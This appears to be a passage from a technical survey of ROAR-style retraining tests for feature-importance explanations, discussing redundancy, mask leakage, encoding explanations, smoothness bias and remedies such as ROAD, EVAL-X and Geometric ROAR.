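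Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove a more general point with two independent coin tosses, where the first toss is the label. The importance scores rank the first toss higher in half of the cases and the second toss higher in the other half, depending on the model or the explainer. Removing the top-ranked feature therefore leaves an average attainable accuracy of 75%. Song and colleagues then replace all the scores with a fixed pair that always ranks the first toss higher. The new scores contain no information about the model, yet attainable accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR result. The example is somewhat artificial, because a model that relied on the second toss would be right only half of the time. It still rules out any general guarantee that a better ROAR result means a more faithful explanation.

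### The quantity that retraining estimates

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define what a test of this kind estimates. Let $X$ be all the features, $Y$ the label, $S$ the set of removed features and $X_{-S}$ the features that remain. With accuracy as the measure of performance, the importance of $S$ is

$$\psi_S = \max_f P\{f(X) = Y\} \;-\; \max_f P\{f(X_{-S}) = Y\}.$$

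$\psi_S$ is the best attainable accuracy with all the features minus the best attainable accuracy without $S$. Each maximum is over all possible classifiers, so $\psi_S$ does not depend on any particular trained model. Williamson and colleagues call it intrinsic importance and distinguish it from a feature's importance within a given algorithm.

With two classes, the best classifier predicts class 1 whenever its probability given the features is above one half. If $S$ adds nothing to the other features, then

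$$P(Y = 1 \mid X) = P(Y = 1 \mid X_{-S}),$$

and the best classifiers with and without $S$ make the same predictions. Their accuracy is the same, so $\psi_S = 0$. In the example with two copies, $x_1$ alone has an importance of 0, and so does $x_2$, but the two together have an importance of 0.5.

However, $\psi_S$ can also be zero when $S$ does add information. In the example with 80% and 90% agreement, the best classifier follows $x_2$. When $x_2$ indicates class 1, the probability of that class is about 97% if $x_1$ agrees and 69% if it disagrees. The feature $x_1$ changes the probability a great deal but never brings it below one half, so removing it does not reduce accuracy. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for the best possible models, an importance of zero proves that the feature adds no information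 if the error measure is cross-entropy, the log-probability loss used to train classifiers, but not if it is squared error. Zero importance does not prove this for accuracy either, which is the measure ROAR usually uses.

ROAR differs from the formula in two ways. Real networks trained on finite data may not reach the best attainable accuracy, and ROAR usually removes different pixels from each image, whereas $S$ is the same for every example. To handle the second difference, Song and colleagues consider the altered image as a whole and use the retrained model's accuracy as a proxy for how much information about the label the image still contains.

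### Leave-one-covariate-out importance

Statisticians estimate this kind of quantity deliberately. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, where "covariate" means an input feature. The analyst fits a model $f$ to all the features, refits it without feature $j$ to get $f_{-j}$, and measures how much the error on new data increases:

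$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

Here $L$ is any measure of error. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a correct one, LOCO is the drop in accuracy, which is also what a retraining test calculates when it removes one column from a table. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that the definition extends easily to leaving out several features at once.

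Zero is the right LOCO score for a duplicated feature. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor who wants to know whether measuring a certain biomarker is necessary for the best possible prediction of a disease. It is not necessary if another biomarker provides the same information. Williamson and colleagues are instead concerned about dismissing a valuable feature because one algorithm happened to make little use of it.

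A simulation by Ewald and colleagues shows how far the two kinds of importance can diverge. They generated 10,000 observations of five features. The outcome depended on $x_4$ and $x_5$, while $x_3$ was a near copy of $x_4$. $x_1$ and $x_2$ were near copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome. LOCO identified only $x_5$ as important, because $x_4$ adds almost nothing once $x_3$ is known. The fitted linear model, however, contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is close to zero as long as the copies agree. Shuffling the values of $x_1$ without refitting the model increased its error. The model therefore did depend on $x_1$, which refitting without $x_1$ would hide. Ewald and colleagues still consider the shuffling result misleading, because they want to learn about the process that generated the data.

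Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, recommend refitting for a similar reason. (Giles Hooker is not the Hooker of the ROAR papers.) They object to shuffling one of two dependent features because it shifts the data distribution. For example, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender means evaluating the model on pregnant men. In their simulation, five features had the same effect on the outcome, but two of them had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three in random forests and neural networks, though not in linear models. Hooker and Mentch judged these rankings against the coefficients that had generated the data, so their evidence supports refitting more as a way to learn about the data than as a way to learn what a particular forest or network relied on.

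In the statistical literature, *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) also warns that refitting produces an entirely different model, whose error is hard to compare with the original's, and that leaving out one correlated feature at a time can mislead. It recommends leaving out related features as a group. This is practical for a table in which the analyst knows that waist circumference and body mass index are related, but much harder for the pixels of a photograph.

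### Testing at many levels of removal

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the network they evaluated was not the one that produced the importance scores. They also noted that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set is removed. To handle this, they tested at many levels of removal and looked for a sharp fall in accuracy when the last redundant feature was removed.

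A larger version of the example shows how much testing at many removal levels helps. Suppose two of 100 features are copies of the label, the other 98 are noise, and the model uses only one copy. A correct explanation ranks that copy first and gives the other 99 features a score of zero, so the tester removes the first copy at once but reaches the second only by chance. With half of the features removed, average accuracy is about 75%, compared with about 88% for a random ranking, so the correct explainer beats the random baseline. At 10% removal the gap is only four percentage points (95.5% against 99.5%). If an explainer splits the credit between the copies, accuracy falls to 50% after two removals. Testing at many levels therefore helps to tell a correct explanation from a random one, but it still ranks the correct explanation below one that is less faithful to the model.

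For models that select features, such as the Lasso, Hooker and colleagues recommend that before retraining, the tester remove the inputs the model is known to ignore, so that the new model cannot use them. In the example with three features, the tester would first remove $x_2$ and $x_3$. Setting $x_1$ to a constant then lowers accuracy to 50%, and the correct explanation passes. A Lasso's ignored features are easy to find because they have a weight of zero. Hooker and colleagues consider this step unnecessary for neural networks. If a network did ignore a redundant feature, the tester would have to know which one, which is part of what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

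### Recomputing the scores after each retraining

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address redundancy by recomputing the importance scores after each retraining. Their example is a review that calls a film great and then says that the reviewer liked it. If a model relies on "great", removing that word and retraining may have no effect, because the new model can use "liked". In their method, Recursive ROAR, the tester replaces the top 10% of the words with a neutral placeholder, retrains, and uses the new model's importance scores to choose the next 10%. The earlier replacements stay in place. A faithful explainer should find "liked" as soon as a model begins to rely on it.

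In the example with two copies, the tester removes $x_1$ first. The new model uses $x_2$, so a faithful explainer now identifies $x_2$ as important. After the second removal, accuracy drops to 50%, compared with an average of 83% for random removal. Madsen and colleagues also tried the method on the artificial data from the original ROAR paper, using a linear model's weights as importance scores. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct ranking, while plain ROAR gave a worse one.

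They then compared four explainers on eight text datasets with two kinds of network. One was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, with an attention layer whose weights can serve as importance scores. The other was RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. Each result is an average over five training runs. To summarise a curve in one number, they measure how far it lies below the random baseline. If $b(t)$ is the performance after random removal of a fraction $t$ and $p(t)$ the performance after removal according to the explainer, the score is essentially

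$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(t) - p(t)\big)\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big(b(t) - b(1)\big)\,dt}.$$

A score of 100% would mean that performance fell to its lowest level immediately, and a negative score means that the explainer did worse than random. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Task | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
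|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in health records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Questions needing three facts (bAbI-3) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No explainer is best in every case. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients does worse than random for the LSTM and better than plain gradients for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that Integrated Gradients was rarely worth the extra computation, since it took about 50 times as much as plain gradients.

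The diabetes records show the effect of redundancy most clearly. They average over 2,000 words and repeat a lot of information. With plain ROAR, gradients did not beat the random baseline on these records, but with Recursive ROAR they did for both networks. Removing 10% at a time can still leave copies of the same information behind. When Madsen and colleagues removed one word at a time and recomputed the Integrated Gradients scores after each removal, removing ten words reduced RoBERTa's performance on the diabetes task to 55%. Removing about 51 words in one step had reduced it only to 65%.

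Madsen and colleagues treat failure in the plain ROAR test as inconclusive, but they take failure to beat the random baseline in Recursive ROAR as a sign that the explainer is not faithful. This second inference seems too strong, because they also report that the pattern of removed words can reveal the correct class and raise accuracy, which makes an explainer look less faithful than it is. Recursion also doesn't prevent unfaithful explainers from scoring well. An explainer that ignored the model and ranked features by their correlation with the label would remove both copies first and get the best possible score.

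### Whether the result applies to the original model

Recursive ROAR moves even further from the original model, because from the second step on it tests explanations of retrained models. Madsen and colleagues accept this and say the method evaluates explanations for an architecture, not for one trained instance. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes plain ROAR as more of an indicator of how well an explainer finds a dataset's key features.

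Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use this point to dispute the usual argument for retraining, which is that a deletion test cannot separate lost information from distribution shift. They reply that the result is unambiguous for a single trained model, because the tester replaced some features and this changed the model's prediction. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

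They still object to unfamiliar inputs, but for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from data. If a model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative without ever seeing the placeholder, its output for the placeholder depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. Every importance score that compares a word with the placeholder then depends on them too. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

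Counterfactual Training prepares a model for deletion tests by adding a copy of every text to its training batch, with most of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. Because the model has already trained on incomplete texts, a tester can run a deletion test without retraining it, even for a single prediction. The method lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

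The special training also made a large difference to deletion tests. One test measured how much a model's confidence fell when the words in an explanation were removed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words chosen by LIME, a widely used explainer, lowered the confidence of ordinary models by 52 points and that of the specially trained models by 36. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal changes the prediction. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar method, hiding between 0 and 100% of the words in half of each training batch, and reports no loss of performance. Neither method can help with a model that is already in use, because retraining it this way would also produce a different model.

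The argument that ROAR measures the data rests on the formula for $\psi_S$, in which the original model does not appear, and on the examples where two models trained on the same data rely on different features. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) suggests a way to describe this variation. It defines a model's reliance on a feature as the factor by which the model's error grows when the feature's values are scrambled, then looks for the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type that predict almost equally well. When $x_1$ is one of two copies of a feature, some accurate models do not rely on it at all and others rely on it completely. Retraining cannot show which kind the original model was.

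The lower end of that range also gives the best argument that retraining can reveal something about the original model. If every accurate model needs the features in $S$, then an accurate original model needs them too. Suppose the original model classifies 90% of examples correctly and no classifier without $S$ can exceed 80%. The original model must then use at least one feature in $S$, since otherwise it would be a classifier without $S$ that exceeds 80%. The same reasoning applies to the example with two copies, where removing both lowers accuracy to 50% and the original model does use one of them.

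Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, reach a related conclusion about explanations that consist of a small part of a graph. Such a part may contain nearly all the information about the true label, or nearly all the information about a classifier's output, and in general neither implies the other. A classifier that always gives the same answer, for instance, is easy to explain however complicated the task is. But the two are linked when the classifier is accurate. Under a condition on the explanations, with two classes and an error rate of $\epsilon$, the information about the label that the explanation misses is at most the information about the output that it misses plus

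$$-\epsilon \log_2 \epsilon - (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon).$$

This is 0.08 bits for an error rate of 1% and 0.72 bits for an error rate of 20%, while the label itself contains at most one bit. The link is therefore tight only for very accurate classifiers. Even then, it concerns the information a feature carries, not whether the model uses that feature. For example, if a feature is duplicated and the model uses only one copy, either copy fully predicts the model's output.

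The argument from accuracy holds only if the retrained networks come close to the best attainable accuracy. Even then, it shows only that the original model uses something in $S$, not which features it uses or how much it relies on them. This is almost trivial when $S$ contains 90% of a photograph's pixels, and a random choice of pixels passes the same test. Ranking explainers also requires assuming that networks with the same architecture and training data tend to rely on the same features. Averaging over several training runs describes what is typical of such networks, but Caraker and colleagues' results show that an individual model can differ considerably from the average when features are correlated.

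## How the shape of the removed region distorts the score

ROAR could still score explainers wrongly even if every network trained on the same data relied on the same features. The positions of the removed pixels can reveal the label to the retrained network, which keeps accuracy high and makes a good explainer look bad. ROAR also favours explainers with blurry maps, because removing one solid region destroys much more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels.

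### A removal mask that reveals the label

In a dataset of two-pixel images, class L has a bright left pixel (1) and a dark right pixel (0), and class R has the reverse. A model can classify these images by finding the bright pixel, and a faithful explainer ranks that pixel first. Replacing it with grey (½) turns class L images into (½, 0) and class R images into (0, ½). The remaining pixel is dark in both classes, so its value doesn't reveal the label. But a new network trained on the altered images can read the class from the position of the grey pixel, so accuracy stays at 100% and the explainer fails the test despite being faithful.

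Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this problem with mutual information. Uncertainty about a class $C$ is its entropy, $H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. The mutual information between an image $x$ and the class is the average reduction in that uncertainty from seeing the image:

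$$I(x;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid x).$$

The mutual information between the image and the class is zero if the two are independent. It also limits how accurate a classifier can be. For example, with two equally common classes and half a bit of mutual information, the best possible classifier has an accuracy between 75% and 89%.

Let $x'$ be the altered image and $M$ the removal mask. Rong and colleagues split the information that a new network can use into three terms:

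$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{remaining values}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{hidden part of the mask}} .$$

The first term is the information that the remaining pixel values add about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class contained in the mask alone. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add once the altered image is known. If the replacement value is easy to recognise, the whole mask can be recovered from the altered image, so the third term is zero and all the mask's information about the class counts towards accuracy.

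The table gives the terms in bits for three treatments of the two-pixel images.

| Treatment | Class L becomes | Class R becomes | Remaining values | Mask | Hidden part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel set to grey | (½, 0) | (0, ½) | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Bright pixel set to dark | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left pixel always set to grey | (½, 0) | (½, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

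Setting the bright pixel to dark leaves no sign of the removal, so the retrained network can do no better than chance. This is the correct result for a faithful explainer.

The last treatment removes the same fixed set of pixels from every image. A mask that never varies has zero entropy, so it carries no information, and both mask terms are zero whatever the data. Accuracy is still 100%, but only because the right pixel contains the label, which is the redundancy problem from the previous section rather than a leak. Tests on tabular data that delete the same columns from every row, as Katakam's did, are therefore safe from leakage, but they cannot check rankings that differ between rows.

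Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of encoding. An explanation encodes the label if the explainer's choice of features provides information about the label beyond the values of those features. In their example, an explainer for a model that distinguishes pneumonia from a cold selects the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who sees which one the explainer selected knows the likely diagnosis.

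This explainer would do very well on the reverse test, keep and retrain, where the selected features stay and leaked information raises the score. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem in a real explainer, L2X, which trains one network to select features and another to predict the label from them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the second network reached 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel per image. One pixel contains far too little information for that, so the first network must have classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

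ROAR usually penalises leakage, but Puli and colleagues prove that it can also give its best possible score to an encoding explanation. Their data have three coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label agrees with $a$ 90% of the time when $c = 1$, and with $b$ 90% of the time when $c = 0$. The explanation selects $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. Removing the selected feature leaves nothing that predicts the label, so accuracy falls to 50%. Yet the explanation always omits $c$, which a model must use in every example to predict the label well. Similarly, for a patient with chest pain, troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative.

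### How much real masks reveal

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the removal masks alone, as black-and-white patterns with none of the original pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the complete images. A second small network distinguished replaced pixels from original ones with almost no mistakes when the replacement was the mean colour. Under ROAR's usual settings, then, the masks contain a lot of information about the class, and new networks can easily detect them.

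This suggests another reason why basic explainers did worse than random removal in 2019. An explainer's mask often traces the object, so its shape can reveal the class, while a random mask is independent of the class. The high accuracy of networks trained on the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels may come as much from the outline of the gaps as from the remaining pixels.

Leakage can also occur without outlines. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) built nine small datasets from the logical operations AND, OR and XOR, using every possible combination of inputs. Some inputs had no effect on the label. For each of 12 explainers, they kept the inputs with high scores, masked the others and trained new networks. They found that explainers can encode information about the class in the order of their scores, even though the inputs are independent and do not form a picture.

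### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues propose to make the mask hard to see. Their replacement method, noisy linear imputation, assumes that a pixel resembles the pixels around it. In CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. The method has four steps:

1. Treat every removed pixel as an unknown.
2. For each unknown, write an equation that sets it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1.
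3. Insert the values of the neighbours that are still in the image and solve all the equations together.
4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without it, a network could recognise a replaced pixel because it would be exactly the weighted average of its neighbours.

Suppose a tester removes two adjacent pixels, $u$ and $v$, and their remaining neighbours contribute weighted sums of 0.3 and 0.5. The equations are

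$$u = 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{6}v, \qquad v = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{6}u,$$

and the solution is $u \approx 0.39$ and $v \approx 0.57$. A large gap produces thousands of such equations, but each contains at most nine pixels, so a computer solves them quickly.

Noisy linear imputation fills in the removed pixels using the remaining pixels and random noise, so the new values add no information about the class. If accuracy after retraining is lower than when the mean colour fills the removed pixels, this is probably because the network can't detect the mask as well. For SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients with half of the pixels removed, accuracy was 74.95% with the mean colour and 67.52% with noisy linear imputation.

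The method also changed how explainers ranked. A tester can remove the most important pixels first, as in ROAR, or the least important first, as in keep and retrain. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers under both orders and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset | New networks trained? | Agreement with a fixed colour | Agreement with noisy linear imputation |
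|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | yes | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Food 101 | yes | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Food 101 | no | 0.32 | −0.03 |

On CIFAR-10, rankings with and without retraining also became much more alike. Their correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills the gaps with noisy linear imputation and runs the original network on the result. Evaluating one explainer took 33 seconds, about 99% less time than the 3,903 seconds for ROAR. The reduction comes entirely from skipping retraining, since imputation made the evaluation 20% slower when retraining was included.

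The results on Food 101, which has larger photographs, are less favourable. Rankings with and without retraining still correlated at 0.81 in both removal orders. But without retraining, which is how ROAD works, the two orders agreed less than they did with a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves here are close together, so small differences can change a ranking.

Leakage may also be only part of the reason why the two orders disagree. Rong and colleagues tried filling the gaps with a generative network, which hid the mask even better than noisy linear imputation did. Agreement should have risen further if visible masks were the main cause, but it was 0.32 on CIFAR-10 with retraining and −0.07 without. The generative network sometimes invented details, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, which may have disturbed the comparison. Agreement also does not prove that either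 test is right. Rong and colleagues doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, since an explainer could be good at finding irrelevant pixels and less good at ordering the relevant ones.

Unlike ROAR, ROAD skips retraining and tests the network that the explanations are about. Some distribution shift remains, though. In the example with half of the pixels removed, the original network classified 45.63% of the filled images correctly, compared with 67.52% for retrained networks. The tests with and without retraining may still rank explainers similarly.

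ROAD is now a common choice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* used it on ImageNet as a check that accounts for leakage. When the most important pixels were removed first, the paper's new explainer scored best on one of three networks and was within about 0.003 of a competitor on the other two. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applied ROAD with the most important pixels removed first and with the least important removed first, removing 10% to 90% of the pixels.

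Vision transformers divide an image into patches, so a tester can leave the removed patches out of the computation instead of choosing a replacement value. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared this with using fixed values in deletion tests on a breast MRI classifier. The tests measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. With black patches, random removal scored 0.355 and the best explainer 0.346, so the test barely separated them. With the patches left out, the scores were 0.512 and 0.336. The removal method also affected which explainer scored best.

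### Training on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose another remedy, EVAL-X. They train one evaluation network on inputs after removing each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input and its label. The mask is then unrelated to the class, so training does not encourage the network to infer the class from it. The same network then predicts the label from the features that each explainer selects. This also works for tables and text, where there may be no neighbouring values to fill a gap from. F-Fidelity, described in the next section, also trains on random removals.

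EVAL-X makes leakage harder but does not rule it out. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode the label. But if explanations may contain only a few features, that score can be out of reach, and an encoding explanation can then beat a non-encoding one. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this on film reviews, encoding a chosen prediction by selecting words strongly associated with that label. With explanations of 10 tokens (words or parts of words), the evaluation network recovered the encoded prediction in up to 83.7% of cases, and EVAL-X did not flag the explanations as encoding. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, also measures how much information the selection itself gives about the label. They prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

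### A preference for blurry maps

Even when the mask is hidden, masks of the same size can remove different amounts of information. Noisy linear imputation restores a single pixel removed from a blue sky almost exactly, because the neighbouring pixels indicate its colour, but it has no neighbouring pixels from which to restore a bird's whole head.

Song and colleagues measured the difference on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They applied ROAR to two random rankings that used neither a model nor the image's content. ROAR removed scattered pixels under one ranking and a single randomly placed rectangle under the other. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

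| Share of the image removed | Scattered random pixels | One random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

When half of the image is removed, removing the block lowers accuracy by 43 percentage points more than removing scattered pixels. Under ROAR, this would count as a great success, although the block contains no information about any model. The usual baseline removes scattered random pixels, so an explainer that produces compact regions can easily beat it even if the regions are in the wrong place. This casts doubt on the strong scores of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in 2019, as one reviewer suspected at the time.

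### What processing can and cannot add

Song and colleagues base their argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. For example, if someone blurs a photograph without having seen the scene, the blurred version cannot contain more information about the scene than the original.

In their application, $A$ is an importance map, $X$ the input image, and $Z$ the model and explainer that produced the map. A tester turns $A$ into a new map $\tilde{A}$ without consulting the model, the image or the label. The inequality then states that

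$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X).$$

For a given image, the processed map contains no more information about the model and explainer than the original map. If ROAR measured only a map's information about the model, such processing should never improve the score.

The two-coin example outlined in the previous section proves that it can. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent tosses with values 0 and 1, and let the label be $Y = X_1$. $Z$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the importance map is (2, 1) when $Z = 1$ and (1, 2) when $Z = 2$. The map determines $Z$, so it contains 1 bit of information about $Z$.

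The tester sets the higher-scoring feature to 0. This leaves $(0, X_2)$ when $Z = 1$ and $(X_1, 0)$ when $Z = 2$. A new model can meet three different inputs:

| Altered input | How often it occurs | Chance that the label is 1 | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ¼ | 100% | 100% |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | 50% | 50% |
| (0, 0) | ½ | 25% | 75% |

The best attainable accuracy is ¼ × 100% + ¼ × 50% + ½ × 75% = 75%. The remaining uncertainty is ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.81 ≈ 0.66 bits, so the altered input still contains about 0.34 bits of information about the label.

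Song and colleagues then process the map with a fixed rule:

$$\tilde{A} = (A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - \varepsilon), \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1 .$$

The scores add up to 3 in both cases, so the new map is always $(3, 3 - \varepsilon)$ and contains no information about $Z$. The tester now always removes $X_1$, leaving only $X_2$, which is unrelated to the label, so the best attainable accuracy falls to 50%. The ROAR result has improved even though the processing removed all the information the map held about the model and explainer.

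The inequality is a limited argument about faithfulness, because how much information a map contains doesn't determine how good its ranking is. Multiplying every score by −1 keeps all the information but turns a perfect ranking into the worst possible one. Blurring a noisy map could in principle bring its ranking closer to what the model relies on, just as averaging noisy measurements often gives a better estimate. A better score after blurring may therefore be deserved. The random block is clearer evidence of a bias, since no explainer is involved.

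### Blurring real importance maps

Song and colleagues tested how often processing improves the score in practice by applying two simple filters to importance maps. A Gaussian filter blurs the map by averaging nearby importance values. Max-pooling replaces each value with the highest one in the surrounding 3 × 3 square. The researchers compared maps with and without these filters on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. With nine kinds of map, including baselines, this gave 81 comparisons for each filter, each based on the average of five runs.

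| Test | Lower accuracy after max-pooling | Lower accuracy after Gaussian blurring |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

If the filters made no difference, about half of the comparisons would show lower accuracy. The counts leave little doubt about the direction of the effect, although some individual differences are small. The effect was largest on CUB-200. ROAD was as vulnerable as ROAR because it fills the gaps differently but still takes their shape from the importance map.

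Grad-CAM was an exception, with inconclusive results on all three datasets. It takes its scores from a late layer of the network, where each cell covers a large part of the image, and enlarges the result. Its maps are already smooth, so blurring them further changes them little.

Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a removal mask, this is the length of the boundary between removed and remaining pixels. A solid square of 10 × 10 removed pixels has a boundary of 40 pixel edges, while 100 isolated pixels have 400. Across the unprocessed maps, lower total variation correlated with lower accuracy after retraining. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit explains.

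| Pixels removed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A tester could predict most of an explainer's ROAR result from the smoothness of its masks, without knowing whether they highlight the right pixels. Together with the results for the filters and the random block, this correlation makes smoothness a serious alternative explanation for a good score. The correlation alone does not prove a bias, since explainers with smoother maps might also be more faithful.

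There were signs of this problem in 2021, when *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* introduced an explainer whose very detailed maps did slightly worse on ROAR than the smooth maps of Grad-CAM and another method. The explainer's developers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and the gap closed when they smoothed their own maps. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, also notes that SmoothGrad and similar methods often score higher on ROAR and ROAD, but suggests that this is because averaging makes their maps focus on more discriminative features. Song and colleagues' results make that interpretation doubtful.

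The bias matters for current comparisons too. One of the explainers in *What Pixels Are Enough?* blurs its maps by default, which may give it an advantage under ROAD. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses ROAD to judge a training method that smooths a network's internal feature maps. If this also makes the importance maps smoother, a better ROAD score does not show that they are more faithful.

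Song and colleagues recommend that researchers report the total variation of the maps alongside ROAR and ROAD scores, and never rank explainers by the scores alone. They do not advise against using either method. They also warn that the results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or explainer. A natural addition would be a random baseline with the same shape as the explainer's masks, such as random blocks for an explainer that highlights blocks. Song and colleagues' evidence comes from images, and they expect that the bias may take other forms in text and graphs, where blurriness has no comparable meaning.

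### Moving the image instead of removing pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, avoid cutting out a region. They object that in ROAR a pixel keeps all its information until the tester removes it, so accuracy may not fall until every informative pixel is gone. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One explainer scores the pixels (1, 2, 0) and another scores them (2, 1, 0). The first explainer matches the difference better, but either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the images apart. Accuracy therefore falls only after both are removed, which happens at the same point for both explainers.

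Geometric ROAR subtracts a small multiple of the importance map from the image, changing every pixel in proportion to its score. The subtraction leaves faint traces of the map, and a new network can learn to infer the class from them, just as it can from a removal mask. Park and colleagues therefore add noise to the altered image and clean it with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noisy images into realistic ones. They then retrain and count every example that a retrained network has misclassified at any stage so far. When they left out the cleaning step, every explainer did worse than random, which confirms that the networks were again inferring the class from the traces.

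They tested the method on artificial data with 64 features and two classes, for which they knew the correct direction. They mixed this direction with increasing amounts of random noise. Accuracy under Geometric ROAR fell faster the closer the direction was to the correct one, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level. They also used OpenXAI, a benchmark that compares explanations with the known weights of simple models. The table shows how strongly each test's results correlated with the share of truly important features the explainers found.

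| Dataset | Geometric ROAR | ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.97 | −0.75 |
| Heloc (home-equity loans) | 0.95 | −0.63 |
| Synthetic data | 0.66 | −0.87 |

On all three datasets, ROAR tended to rate explainers higher when they agreed less with the known weights. Geometric ROAR did much better, although on Adult Income it had a correlation of only 0.15 with a measure of whether the scores had the right sign.

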